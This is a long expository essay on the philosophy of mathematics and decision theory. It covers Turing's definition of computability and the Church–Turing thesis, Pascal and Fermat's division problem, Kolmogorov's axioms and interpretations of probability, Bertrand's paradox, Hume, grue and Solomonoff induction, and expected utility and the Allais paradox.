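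Turing supposed instead that some machine could test whether any given machine goes on printing digits for ever. He worried that a direct contradiction would leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong", so he showed where the calculation breaks down. His example is a machine that tests every description number in order and copies the first digit of the first machine that passes, the second digit of the second, and so on. Every stage ends, so this machine would also print digits for ever. But when it reaches its own number, it has to copy the digit it is about to write, and it gets stuck.

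He then showed that no machine can determine whether any given machine ever prints a 0, and he used this result to answer Hilbert's problem. For each machine he constructed a logical formula that means roughly "if a machine starts with an empty tape and follows this table, a 0 will appear somewhere". He proved that the formula is provable by the rules of logic exactly when the machine prints a 0. A procedure that could decide which formulas are provable would therefore also determine which machines print a 0, which no machine can do. Hilbert and Ackermann had asked about valid formulas, not provable ones, but Kurt Gödel had shown some years earlier that in this logic the two are the same.

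Paul Bernays, another of Hilbert's collaborators, pointed out some errors in the formal part of the paper. Turing published corrections in 1937 but did not change the description of the clerk.

### Church's definition and Gödel's objection

Alonzo Church, a logician at Princeton, had published the same answer to Hilbert's problem a few months before Turing. He proposed to define an "effectively calculable" function of whole numbers as a recursive one. Roughly, a recursive function is one that a set of equations determines step by step. For example, a + 0 = a and a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1 determine addition, since one can work out 2 + 2 from 2 + 1, and 2 + 1 from 2 + 0. The general definition allows more complicated equations, and so includes Ackermann's function. Church had a second definition, λ-definability, based on repeatedly substituting one expression for another. He and Kleene proved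 that the two definitions cover the same functions, and Turing soon proved that his machines compute exactly those functions.

In a letter of November 1935, which Kleene later quoted, Church reported that Gödel considered his proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". The general concept of a recursive function was largely Gödel's own, but he doubted that it covered every possible calculation. He suggested stating axioms for the generally accepted properties of calculability and seeing what followed from them. Emil Post, who independently devised machines much like Turing's in 1936, objected that Church had presented a hypothesis as a definition, which "blinds us to the need of its continual verification".

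Church argued that if a function's values can be derived one at a time in some system of logic, the function is recursive. But his argument assumed that each step in the system is recursive, and he gave little reason for that. Wilfried Sieg, a historian and philosopher of logic, called this assumption the "stumbling block". It matters because someone who doubts that the whole calculation is recursive can equally doubt that its steps are.

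Gödel accepted Turing's analysis and called it correct "beyond any doubt". He said logicians had not seen the concept of a mechanical procedure sharply until Turing "brought us to the right perspective". But Sieg notes that in a manuscript from the 1930s, Gödel credited the satisfactory definition to Jacques Herbrand, Church and Turing together.

### What the analysis added

A careful logician could reject one definition and accept the other, even though they are mathematically equivalent, because equivalence shows only that they are right or wrong together. The logician Georg Kreisel asked what rules out a "systematic error", and the primitive recursive functions show that the worry is reasonable. Several more definitions have since turned out to be equivalent to Church's and Turing's, which makes a shared mistake less likely but doesn't explain why there is none. Turing's explanation was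 that if a calculation is something a clerk can do, and a clerk has only these few abilities, then the definition leaves nothing out.

By Carnap's criteria, Church's and Turing's definitions were equally exact, and because they covered the same functions, they matched the old concept equally well. Turing added a reason to believe that the match was complete. Church agreed, writing in his review of Turing's paper that Turing's version made the identification with the ordinary idea "evident immediately". Turing's version was also more fruitful, because it led to the universal machine, which Church's had not.

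Logicians accepted Turing's definition quickly. Hilbert and Ackermann had written in 1928 that a systematic treatment of all logical formulas was to be expected, but they removed the sentence from their 1938 edition. In 1939 Hilbert and Bernays published their own proof that the problem was unsolvable, and by 1948 Turing could write that logicians agreed about the definition. Cantor had to wait much longer, although his proof was no harder to check, because he asked people to give up an obvious principle about wholes and parts. Turing's premises were mostly what people already believed about clerks. His definition also had no serious competitor, since every serious attempt to define calculability in general has led to the same functions, whereas pairing and numerosities give different answers about the sizes of infinite collections.

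Turing's paper contains both philosophy and mathematics. In its ninth section he asks what calculating is, separates the essential features from the accidental ones, and answers imagined objections. The sections before and after are mostly constructions and proofs. So one person can do what Austin called the "joint labours of philosophers and mathematicians".

It is less clear whether this favours Williamson or Dai. Turing proposed a model, derived consequences, and compared the model with known cases by showing that his machines can compute π, e and many other familiar numbers. That is how Williamson describes theoretical science. But von Neumann, one of the ablest mathematicians alive, had no idea how to begin, and Turing himself wrote that all arguments for his definition were "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". Neither man knew of any explicit method for finding the right description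 of the clerk.

The two kinds of work may require different abilities, even though Turing did both. He also had unusually good conditions. Hilbert had stated exactly what would count as a solution, and "mechanical" already meant something like "requiring no insight", which is far closer to an exact concept than most concepts philosophers discuss. But Turing's success wasn't a fluke, since Post found the same analysis separately. Post's imaginary worker, who marks and erases boxes according to fixed directions, is nearly the same as Turing's clerk.

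### Can anyone prove the thesis?

The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute every function people can calculate by a mechanical procedure. The converse is easy to show, since a person can follow a machine's table by hand. Kleene gave the usual reason for thinking that nobody can prove the thesis itself. The thesis equates a vague everyday notion with an exact one, and proofs apply only to exact notions. Turing compared "systematic method" to "vegetable", a word that people understand well enough in ordinary use but that has unclear cases, such as tomatoes and streptococci. He wrote that the status of such a claim is "something between a theorem and a definition", and that propaganda suits it better than proof.

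Kleene's reasoning is too hasty. The logician Elliott Mendelson pointed out that the easy converse also involves the everyday notion, yet its proof is as clear as any in mathematics. We can still prove things about a vague concept in the cases where it clearly applies.

Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis*, followed Gödel's suggestion. Three of their axioms describe any step-by-step procedure. Roughly, the procedure passes through a sequence of states, only the structure of a state matters and not the particular objects in it, and each step depends on only a limited part of the state. A fourth axiom allows only undeniably computable operations at the start, so that a procedure can't begin with an uncomputable function built in. From the four axioms, they proved that every numerical function such a procedure computes is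 recursive.

Saul Kripke argued for the thesis in another way. In a 2000 invited paper, *From the Church-Turing Thesis to the First-Order Algorithm Theorem*, he complained that logicians relied too heavily on Turing's paper to justify the thesis. In the version he published in 2013, he treated a calculation as a special kind of deduction. If the instructions are "put 2 in the box" and then "add 3 to what is in the box", it follows logically that the box contains 5. Kripke assumed that the logic Hilbert's problem was about can express every step of a mathematical argument. By Gödel's completeness theorem, there is then a formal proof of each result, and Turing had described a machine that eventually finds every formal proof. So a machine can reach the result of any human calculation.

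Both proofs are valid, but each has a premise that connects an informal notion with a formal one. One requires us to judge that the axioms hold for every mechanical procedure, and the other that Hilbert's logic can express every step of mathematical reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that such a proof convinces only people who accept a further thesis "seemingly of the same nature". That is right, but the proofs still make the judgement easier. It is easier to judge whether each step of a procedure depends on a limited part of the state than to judge all at once whether every calculable function is recursive. Turing's own argument has the same form. The theorem is that a machine can do the work of any clerk who fits the description, and the judgement is that clerks do fit it. The definition of an infinite sum as a limit also connects an informal idea with an exact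 one, and few people object that it is unproved.

A different objection allows that the thesis is true. Rescorla (2007), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, argues that Turing's work doesn't give a non-circular analysis of calculating with numbers. Machines operate on symbols, so calculating with numbers requires a rule for which symbols stand for which numbers. With a contrived enough rule, even a trivial machine would "compute" a function that nobody can calculate. The rule itself must therefore be computable, but computability is what the analysis was supposed to explain.

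### Minds and physical systems

The thesis concerns what a person can do by following rules with pencil and paper. People often cite it for much broader claims, such as that a computer could simulate any physical process, including a brain. Robin Gandy, Turing's only doctoral student, was perhaps the first to separate such claims clearly from the thesis. In 1980 he proved that a large class of machines, including ones that do many things at once, can compute no more than Turing's can, assuming limits on how small their parts are and how fast signals travel.

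A machine without such limits could do more. Suppose a machine speeds up on the schedule of Thomson's lamp, so that it completes infinitely many steps in two minutes. To determine whether a program stops, the machine writes 0 on a square, runs the program, and changes the 0 to 1 if the program stops. After two minutes, the square shows the right answer. Unlike the lamp, the square changes at most once, so its final state is not in doubt. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, but some physicists and logicians have proposed using gravity's effect on time to similar ends. It is still an open question, largely for physicists, whether the laws of physics permit any process that a Turing machine couldn't simulate.

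Philosophers still dispute what makes a physical object a computer. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that even a rock passes through a long series of states, and that we can label these to match the states of any simple computing machine. John Searle claimed that, under a suitable description, the wall behind him was running a word processor. David Chalmers replied that besides matching the machine's states, the object would have to behave correctly for all the other inputs it might have received, and a rock wouldn't. Turing's definition doesn't settle the dispute, because it specifies an abstract machine and not when a physical object counts as one.

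The largest remaining question concerns minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence related the traditional mind–body problem to his concept of computability. Others have tried to use the theorems of the 1930s to show that minds are not machines. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that for any consistent machine that proves truths of arithmetic, Gödel's methods produce a statement that the machine can't prove but that we can see is true. The usual reply is that we can see this only if we know the machine is consistent, and we might well not know that about a machine as complicated as a human mind. *Gödel's theorems and Church's thesis* (1983) describes such attempts up to then as inconclusive and quotes Lucas's admission that applying the theorem to minds is difficult.

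Gödel too came to think that Turing had missed something. In 1972 he objected that the mind "is not static, but constantly developing", so the number of its distinguishable states might grow without limit. This objection fails against the definition of "computable", because Turing was describing a clerk who follows fixed instructions, and a clerk who developed new ways of thinking halfway through would no longer be following them. But Turing's analysis of the clerk leaves open whether people who are not following instructions can do things that no machine can.

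## Chance and induction: a question that only partly left

Logicians needed only a few years in the 1930s to agree on what "computable" means. Mathematicians began to calculate chances properly in 1654 but had no standard axioms until 1933, and people still disagree about what those axioms describe.

Probability theory started with a question about gambling. Two players each put 32 coins into a pot, and the first to win three rounds takes all 64. Each has an even chance of winning every round. They have to stop when one of them leads two rounds to one. How should they share the pot?

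In a textbook of 1494, Luca Pacioli divided the pot of an unfinished game in proportion to the rounds each player had won. By his rule, someone who won the first round of a very long game would get everything if play stopped there. Niccolò Tartaglia noticed this in the sixteenth century and based the division on the size of the lead relative to the length of the game. But in a game to 100, his rule gives the same division at 65 to 55 as at 99 to 89, even though in the second case the leader needs just one more round. Tartaglia suspected that any division would give the players grounds for a lawsuit.

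In 1654 the Chevalier de Méré, a gambler, put the problem to Blaise Pascal, who discussed it by letter with Pierre de Fermat. In his letter of 29 July, translated in *Fermat and Pascal on Probability*, Pascal considers what would happen if the two players went one more round. If the leader won, he would take all 64 coins. If he lost, the score would be two all, and each player would take back his 32. The leader is sure of 32 coins and has an even chance of getting the other 32, so the players should split those equally. He gets 48 and his opponent 16.

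Pascal then worked backwards. If the score is two rounds to none, the next round gives the leader either all 64 coins or the position Pascal had just valued at 48, so the leader's share is 56. If the score is one to none, the next round leads to a position worth either 56 or 32, so the share is 44. Pacioli would have awarded the leader all 64.

Fermat counted cases instead. Two more rounds are certain to settle the game, and they can go four equally likely ways: the leader wins both, only the first, only the second, or neither. He takes the pot in the first three cases, so his fair share is three quarters of 64, or 48. Pascal was delighted that their answers agreed, and wrote that "the truth is the same at Toulouse and at Paris".

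The decisive step, taken before any arithmetic, was to change what a fair share depends on. Pacioli and Tartaglia had treated it as a reward for rounds already played, while Pascal and Fermat made it depend only on what could still happen. This was an explication in Carnap's sense, and no theorem shows that it is what "fair" means. It was accepted because it started from cases that nobody disputed (equal shares at two all) and because two different methods gave the same answer. That is close to Williamson's picture of theoretical science. But capable mathematicians had been looking at the problem for 160 years, and nothing they knew had led them to consider the rounds still to come instead of those already played.

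After that, people could find one another's mistakes. In another problem, a man bets that he will throw a six within eight throws, and misses three times. His opponent then offers to pay him to give up the fourth throw. Pascal had valued that throw at 125/1296 of the pot. Fermat answered that it was worth 1/6 of the pot, since the whole pot was still at stake. Pascal's figure would be right only if the man had also sold his first three throws, and so had already taken part of the money. In July Pascal agreed that Fermat had also divided the stakes correctly in the dice problem.

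De Méré found the new arithmetic harder to accept. It pays to bet on at least one six in four throws of a die, because the odds of winning are 671 to 625. He reasoned that it should pay equally well to bet on at least one double six in 24 throws of two dice, because 24 is to the 36 possible outcomes of two dice as 4 is to the 6 outcomes of one. But the chance of winning that bet is only about 49 per cent. According to Pascal, he declared that arithmetic was "demented".

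### Kolmogorov's axioms

For the next two centuries mathematicians defined probability roughly as Fermat had used it: the number of equally likely cases in which something happens, divided by the total number of equally likely cases. This definition works for fair dice, but not for a loaded die or the chance that a man of sixty will reach seventy. It also looks circular, because "equally likely" seems to mean "equally probable".

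The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published the axioms that are now standard in 1933, in a book of 62 pages. He started with the set of all possible outcomes, and treated an event as a set of outcomes. When someone throws a die, for example, the event "even" consists of 2, 4 and 6. His rules for probabilities are short:

- Every event has a probability, which is never negative.
- The event that includes every possible outcome has probability 1.
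- If two events can't both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities.
- If each event in an endless series lies inside the one before, and no outcome belongs to all of them, then their probabilities shrink towards zero.

The last rule matters only when there are infinitely many outcomes, and it is the most debatable. It excludes a lottery in which every whole number has the same chance of winning. That chance would have to be zero, since otherwise enough tickets together would have a probability above 1. But then the winning number would be certain to exceed a million, a billion, and any other number you name, whereas the rule requires these probabilities to shrink toward zero. Kolmogorov gave no argument that such a lottery is impossible. He wrote that one could hardly explain what the rule means in experience, and that he adopted it because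 it had proved useful, a reason that fits Carnap's criterion of fruitfulness.

*The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Shafer and Vovk, 2006) shows that nearly all the mathematics in Kolmogorov's book came from earlier work, especially by Émile Borel and Maurice Fréchet. Kolmogorov's achievement was to put it together and assert that nothing more was needed. He also thought that axioms should come with an account of their real meaning, and gave one in about two pages. On his account, if someone repeats a trial many times, an event should occur in roughly the proportion that its probability indicates, and if its probability is very small, one can be practically certain that it won't happen in a single trial. Shafer and Vovk note that people seldom quote these two pages, though everyone uses the axioms. Mathematicians could accept the axioms without accepting Kolmogorov's philosophy or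 any other.

They could do so because the axioms don't determine what a probability is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out that lengths, areas and masses, which aren't probabilities, also obey the axioms once we count the whole as 1.

### What a probability is

Bertrand Russell joked in 1929 that probability was the most important concept in modern science, especially since "nobody has the slightest notion what it means". There are now several well-developed accounts of what probability means, each with a well-known difficulty.

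On the frequency view, which Kolmogorov largely took from Richard von Mises, the probability of heads is the proportion of heads in a long run of tosses. Insurers use probability in much this way. But tomorrow happens only once, so to give rain tomorrow a frequency, a forecaster has to choose a group of days to compare it with, such as all days, all December days, or days with the same air pressure. Each group gives a different figure.

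The propensity view identifies probability with a physical tendency. A radium atom has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year, and this seems to be a fact about that one atom, whatever other atoms do. The view has trouble with reasoning from effects to causes. The probability calculus gives a probability that a patient with a positive test has the disease, but the test result has no tendency to produce the disease, which was there first. It is therefore unclear whether propensities obey all the axioms of probability.

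A third view is that a probability is a person's degree of belief. If a coin has already landed under a cup, its tendencies no longer matter, but you may still be as confident of heads as of tails. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti showed how to work out these degrees of belief from a person's preferences among bets. This view applies to almost anything, including elections and past events. But two people can obey the axioms of probability and still disagree widely about the chance of rain. Some philosophers therefore want a further concept, the degree to which the evidence supports a claim, regardless of how confident anyone is.

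These may be several useful concepts that share a calculus. If so, it would be a mistake to ask which one probability "really" is. I don't think that would end the whole dispute, because scientists have to choose between them.

 

Suppose a trial finds that patients on a new drug recovered more often. A statistician who treats probabilities as degrees of belief can ask how probable it is that the drug works. A strict frequentist thinks that question has no answer, because the drug either works or doesn't, and there is no long run of cases over which to measure a frequency. She instead asks how often a useless drug would produce results at least this good.

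### Bertrand's chords

The axioms also leave the starting probabilities open. An old guide to choosing them is the principle of indifference, by which we treat possibilities as equally probable if we have no reason to favour any of them. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand tested this kind of reasoning in an 1889 textbook.

One of his puzzles has a definite solution. Of three identical boxes, one holds two gold medals, one holds two silver medals, and one holds one of each, with each medal in its own drawer. You pick a box, open a drawer and find gold. The chance that you have the mixed box is 1/3, not 1/2 as it may seem with only two boxes left. You were equally likely to open any of the six drawers, and only one of the three that contain gold is in the mixed box.

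Careful counting does not help with another of his puzzles. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. Someone draws a chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- *Choose the ends.* Put one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle and choose the other at random on the circle. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if it ends on the arc opposite. The answer is 1/3.
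- *Choose the distance from the centre.* Each side of the triangle lies halfway between the centre and the circle. A chord is longer than a side if it passes closer to the centre than that. If every distance is equally likely, the answer is 1/2.
- *Choose the midpoint.* Pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has it as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies within a smaller circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The answer is 1/4.

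All three calculations are correct and consistent with Kolmogorov's axioms. They differ in what they treat as equally likely, and the phrase "at random" doesn't specify which outcomes those are. The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued in 1973 for 1/2, because only that answer stays the same if we shift the circle slightly or change its size. His argument fits straws thrown onto a circle from a distance. If a machine picks two points on the rim instead, the answer is 1/3. Choosing between the answers therefore requires knowing how the chord is produced, which means no longer reasoning from ignorance.

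### Hume's problem and "grue"

Starting probabilities matter most when people reason from what they have observed to what they have not. David Hume asked in 1739 what justifies this reasoning. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, uses Hume's example of bread, which has always nourished us and which we expect to keep nourishing us.

Hume considered two kinds of argument for that expectation. Pure reasoning can't establish it, because "it implies no contradiction that the course of nature may change". An argument from experience would have to assume that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which is what it is supposed to show. Someone who replies that this assumption has always worked so far is using it again. Hume thought that custom rather than argument makes us expect bread to nourish us, and he didn't suggest that we stop expecting it.

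One reply to Hume is that we need to show only that the next loaf will *probably* nourish us, but that probability depends on the probabilities we start with. Suppose two people have each eaten 100 nourishing loaves. One began by giving every possible sequence of good and bad loaves the same probability. Sequences that continue with a good loaf are then exactly as probable as those that continue with a bad one, so for her the chance that the next loaf is good is still 1/2, and would be after a million good loaves. The other began, like Pierre-Simon Laplace, by supposing that bread has some fixed but unknown chance of nourishing, with every value equally probable. For him the chance is 101/102. Both obey Kolmogorov's axioms, because the calculus shows only how to get from starting probabilities to later ones. Hume's question becomes which starting probabilities are justified.

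In the mid-twentieth century, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that it isn't enough to assume that nature is uniform. Suppose that a thing is "grue" if it is green and examined before 2050, or blue and not examined before 2050. Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one is also grue. An emerald first dug up in 2051 will be green if the green pattern continues, but blue if the grue pattern continues.

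The obvious objection is that "grue" is an artificial word with a date hidden in it. Goodman answered by defining "bleen" as blue if examined before 2050 and green otherwise. People who had grown up with these two words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2050, and otherwise bleen", so to them "green" would be the word with the hidden date. He proposed that we rely on words that people have long used in successful predictions. This describes our practice well but, like Hume's appeal to custom, doesn't justify it.

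### Solomonoff's method

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, an American who had studied with Carnap, published a general way to choose the starting probabilities. It works as follows:

1. Write down everything observed so far as a string of 0s and 1s.
2. Choose a universal machine of Turing's kind, and consider every possible program for it.
3. Keep the programs whose output begins with the observed string. Give each a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. A program of 10 bits gets 1/1024, which is the chance of writing it by tossing a coin ten times.
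4. The probability that the next symbol is 1 is the share of the total weight that belongs to programs that print a 1 next.

Suppose the data are 010101 and, for simplicity, that only two programs reproduce them. One is 10 bits long and prints 01 for ever. The other is 13 bits long and prints 010101 and then only 1s. Their weights are 1/1024 and 1/8192, so the shorter program has eight ninths of the total, and the method predicts that the next bit will be 0 with a probability of about 89 per cent. A 1 would rule out the shorter program. The longer program resembles "grue" because it follows the familiar pattern up to a point and then changes. It gets less weight because the change takes extra bits to describe.

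There is a guaranteed limit on how badly the method can predict. Each prediction receives a penalty that depends on the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, 1 for 1/2, 2 for 1/4, 3 for 1/8, and so on. If some program of 1,000 bits generates the data, the total penalty will never exceed 1,000, however many predictions the method makes. The method can therefore give the actual outcome a probability of 1/4 or less at most 500 times.

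The proof relies on the correct program never dropping out, which means the total weight of the surviving programs never falls below that program's own weight, 2 to the power of minus 1,000. Each penalty of 1 corresponds to halving the total, and the total can't be halved more than 1,000 times without falling below that limit. A similar guarantee covers sources that involve chance, such as a biased coin, if a program can calculate the probabilities. The method's predictions then almost certainly approach the true probabilities.

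This does not refute Hume, because the guarantee of finding the truth assumes that some program generates the data or its probabilities. As Sterkenburg points out in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), that is still an assumption about the world, although a very broad one. One could claim only that, whatever the world is like, the method does nearly as well as any method a computer could run. That weaker claim would not promise Hume's sceptic that the method will succeed.

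### Why no computer can run it

A computer can't run Solomonoff's method either. The only way to find out whether a program reproduces the data is to run it, and it may run forever without printing anything more. A computer can run all the programs for longer and longer, adding each one's weight to a total when its output matches the data. The total never falls, but there is no way to tell how much further it will rise. Each prediction is a ratio of two such totals, so an estimate of it can rise or fall, and there is no way to know how close it is to the true value.

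A cleverer design would not avoid this. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Carnap's attempt to construct a logic of induction. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by calculating its prediction at each step and choosing a next symbol to which it gives a probability of 1/2 or less. A computer can also generate this sequence, yet the predictor gets a penalty of at least 1 at every step and never learns the pattern. So no computable method can learn every computable pattern. Putnam's argument applies to predictions the same diagonal method that Cantor applied to decimals and Turing to programs.

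The other main difficulty is that program lengths depend on the choice of machine. One could design a universal machine on which the program for 010101 followed by 1s has only 3 bits. That program's weight would then be 1/8, against 1/1024 for the steady pattern, and the method would predict a 1 with a probability of more than 99 per cent. Goodman's speakers of "grue" could build such a machine and find it natural.

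Defenders reply that any universal machine can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so the choice of machine adds only a constant to the lengths. But the constant can be arbitrarily large, and people have to make predictions before they have unlimited data. Defenders also propose computable approximations in reply to the first difficulty. Sterkenburg describes an objection to combining the two replies. Different versions of the full method agree in the long run when a computable source generates the data, but two computable approximations may never agree.

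### Does science have a formalisation that philosophy lacks?

Dai has challenged people who call philosophy a science to produce something like Solomonoff induction for philosophy. But Solomonoff induction covers only part of science. It takes a string of data and extends it, while scientists also decide what to measure, design experiments and invent concepts. Given a long record of temperatures, the method would predict the next one, but somebody first had to see that temperature was worth recording and build a thermometer. Carnap had no rule for that part of explication, and Solomonoff's theory doesn't supply one.

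Sterkenburg argues that the method does not explain why scientists are right to prefer simple theories, though many of its admirers think it does. The guarantee holds because every program gets some weight, and the proof works equally well if some long programs get more weight than some short ones. Only the size of the limit on the total penalty changes. Nearly all long programs must get tiny weights, because there are infinitely many programs and the weights have to add up to a finite total, but this arithmetic gives no reason to expect the world to be simple. The theorem therefore gives someone who doesn't already trust short programs no reason to prefer Solomonoff's weights.

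There is also little reason to think the method describes what successful researchers do. Some writers suggest that machine learning is gradually approaching Solomonoff's ideal, but Sterkenburg replies that this claim is nearly empty, because any computable method approximates the ideal on some suitable universal machine. The same objection could be made to the claim that scientists approximate it, since almost any habit of prediction, including a bad one, does so on some machine.

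A more modest version of Dai's challenge still stands. People can define perfect prediction precisely enough to prove that no computer can achieve it, but nobody has defined perfect success in philosophy that precisely. Defining a good philosophical position as one that survives every possible objection would not settle which positions are good, because philosophers disagree about which objections succeed.

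Dai's explanation that science advances faster because we understand it better is less convincing. Scientists had made rapid progress for some three hundred years before Solomonoff published his theory in 1964. Dai could answer that the theory formalised an understanding scientists already had in a less exact form. A simpler explanation is that people can check whether predictions come true, so they can tell good methods from bad ones without understanding why the good ones work.

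### What stayed behind

Only the calculation of probabilities left philosophy. Pascal and Fermat agreed within weeks on how to divide the pot of an interrupted game, Christiaan Huygens published a textbook three years later, and philosophers now have no special authority over such problems. But after centuries of work, people who agree about all the calculations still disagree about what probabilities are and what justifies the ones we start with.

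This remainder is larger than the one left by limits, because a statistician can't analyse a drug trial without adopting, at least tacitly, some view of what probabilities are for. Engineers who build learning systems are in a similar position. Sterkenburg stresses that every method a computer can run must favour some patterns over others, and advises engineers to ask which assumptions suit which kinds of data. This is a local, practical version of Hume's question, and it often has an answer.

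Mathematicians have also made progress on the general version, though mostly by ruling answers out. Before Putnam, philosophers could hope for a single rule of induction that anyone could follow and that would eventually detect any pattern a computer could produce. Philosophers now have to give up part of that hope, and which part is still a philosophical question.

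## Rational choice: settled theorems and disputed axioms

People mostly want probabilities to help them decide what to do. When Pascal divided the pot of an interrupted game, he gave each player the average of what that player might still win, weighted by the chances. Mathematicians call this average the expected value, and at first they assumed it was the right price for a gamble.

In 1713 Nicolas Bernoulli described a game that is a problem for this assumption. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The chances are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so each possible outcome adds $1 to the expected value. There are infinitely many outcomes, so the expected value is infinite. Under the assumption, a player should give everything she owns to play once, even though three games in four pay $4 or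 less.

His cousin Daniel Bernoulli published an answer in 1738. An extra $100 matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so we should average the usefulness of the money to the player, which economists now call its utility. He proposed that utility grows with the logarithm of wealth, so doubling your money always adds the same amount of utility. The prizes in this game are $1 doubled once, twice, three times and so on, and the average number of doublings is two, so the game is worth $4 if we ignore what the player already owns. The Swiss mathematician Gabriel Cramer had suggested the square root ten years earlier, which makes the game worth about $5.83.

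Nobody could tell which of them was right, because neither had a way to measure utility. Bernoulli also hadn't explained why a reasonable person should care about the average. Someone who takes thousands of small gambles can expect to end up close to it, but people choose a career or agree to a dangerous operation only a few times in their lives.

### From preferences to utilities

In 1926, Frank Ramsey wrote a paper that derived degrees of belief from bets and showed how to measure utility. Suppose a man prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples, and is indifferent between getting a pear and tossing a coin for an orange or an apple. On Ramsey's scale, the pear is then halfway between the other two. If he is also indifferent between getting a pear and getting an orange if it rains tomorrow but an apple if it doesn't, he must think rain is as likely as heads. Enough preferences of this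 kind reveal both how much he wants things and how strongly he believes things. Ramsey died in 1930, and few economists read the paper when it was published the following year.

John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out a similar theory for lotteries with known chances. They stated their axioms in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) and added the proof to the second edition in 1947. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives a modern version with four axioms. Imagine a woman who would most like a week in Rome, would next choose a week in Wales, and least wants to stay at home:

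- *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
- *Transitivity.* If she finds one lottery at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, she finds the first at least as good as the third.
- *Continuity.* There is some chance of Rome, with home as the alternative, that she finds exactly as good as Wales for certain.
- *Independence.* Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which she prefers. Since she prefers Rome to Wales, she also prefers a coin toss between Rome and home to a coin toss between Wales and home.

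The proof starts by giving Rome a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. If she finds a 70 per cent chance of Rome exactly as good as Wales, then Wales has a utility of 0.7. If she is then offered a coin toss between Wales and home, independence lets us replace Wales with a 70 per cent chance of Rome, and she will find the result just as good. The coin toss then amounts to a 35 per cent chance of Rome. We can reduce every lottery over these holidays to a chance of Rome in this way, and she prefers the lottery with the larger chance. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, which here is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35.

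So anyone whose preferences obey the axioms chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, though she may not calculate anything. Only the zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. The argument doesn't depend on the long run, so it also applies to choices that people make only once. Some theorists think utility measures a real quantity, such as strength of desire, and others regard it as a convenient summary of a person's preferences.

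In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to choices without known chances, such as whether to add a sixth egg that may be rotten to an omelette. He derived both a person's utilities and her probabilities from axioms about preferences among acts. His counterpart to the independence axiom is the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, a businessman who would buy a property whether the Democrat or the Republican won the election should buy it without waiting for the result.

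Economists took up expected utility within about a decade, though some resisted at first. Paul Samuelson rejected the independence axiom until 1950, when an exchange of letters with Savage changed his mind. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had not listed independence as an axiom, but in 1952 Edmond Malinvaud pointed out that they had assumed it implicitly by treating equally good options as interchangeable.

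Nobody disputes the proofs. They show that a person who rejects expected utility must reject at least one axiom, so critics know to examine the axioms. But a proof from axioms can't show that a rational person has to obey them. Even completeness is open to doubt. Someone who can't decide whether to become a lawyer or a musician may still be undecided when the law firm offers slightly more money. If she had found the two careers equally good, the extra money should have settled it.

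### Allais's two choices

In 1953, the French economist Maurice Allais made the best-known attack on independence. He described two choices between lotteries. First, would you rather have A or B?

- A pays $1 million for certain.
- B gives an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, and a 1 per cent chance of nothing.

Then, would you rather have C or D?

- C gives an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, and otherwise nothing.
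- D gives a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, and otherwise nothing.

Most people prefer A to B and D to C, but no utilities fit both preferences. Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0, winning $1 million has a utility of 1, and winning $5 million has a utility of v. Preferring A to B requires 1 to be more than 0.89 + 0.1v, so v must be less than 1.1. Preferring D to C requires 0.1v to be more than 0.11, so v must be more than 1.1.

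The conflict with the sure-thing principle is easier to see if one ticket out of a hundred decides each lottery:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

A and B pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. If we ignore those tickets, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. By the sure-thing principle, someone who prefers A to B must prefer C to D.

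Savage treated the popular answers as a mistake, though he admitted in his 1954 book that he had given them himself at first. After arranging the lotteries by ticket, he came to prefer C to D and wrote that he had corrected an error.

A good argument supports him. Suppose a woman prefers A to B and D to C, and then learns that her ticket is one of the first eleven. Both choices are now between a certain $1 million and ten chances in eleven of $5 million. If she now prefers the certain million, she will regret having chosen D, and if she prefers the gamble, she will regret having chosen A. She might avoid the regret by sticking to her original plan or by refusing to hear anything about her ticket, but it seems odd for a reasonable person to turn down free information.

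Allais thought the axiom was at fault, because people reasonably care about how widely a gamble's outcomes are spread as well as their average utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two coffee drinkers who each prefer one cup to a coin toss between two cups and none. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but doesn't want to risk getting none. Expected utility theory can explain both preferences only if the second cup is worth less than the first to each drinker, which is false of the one who would enjoy both equally.

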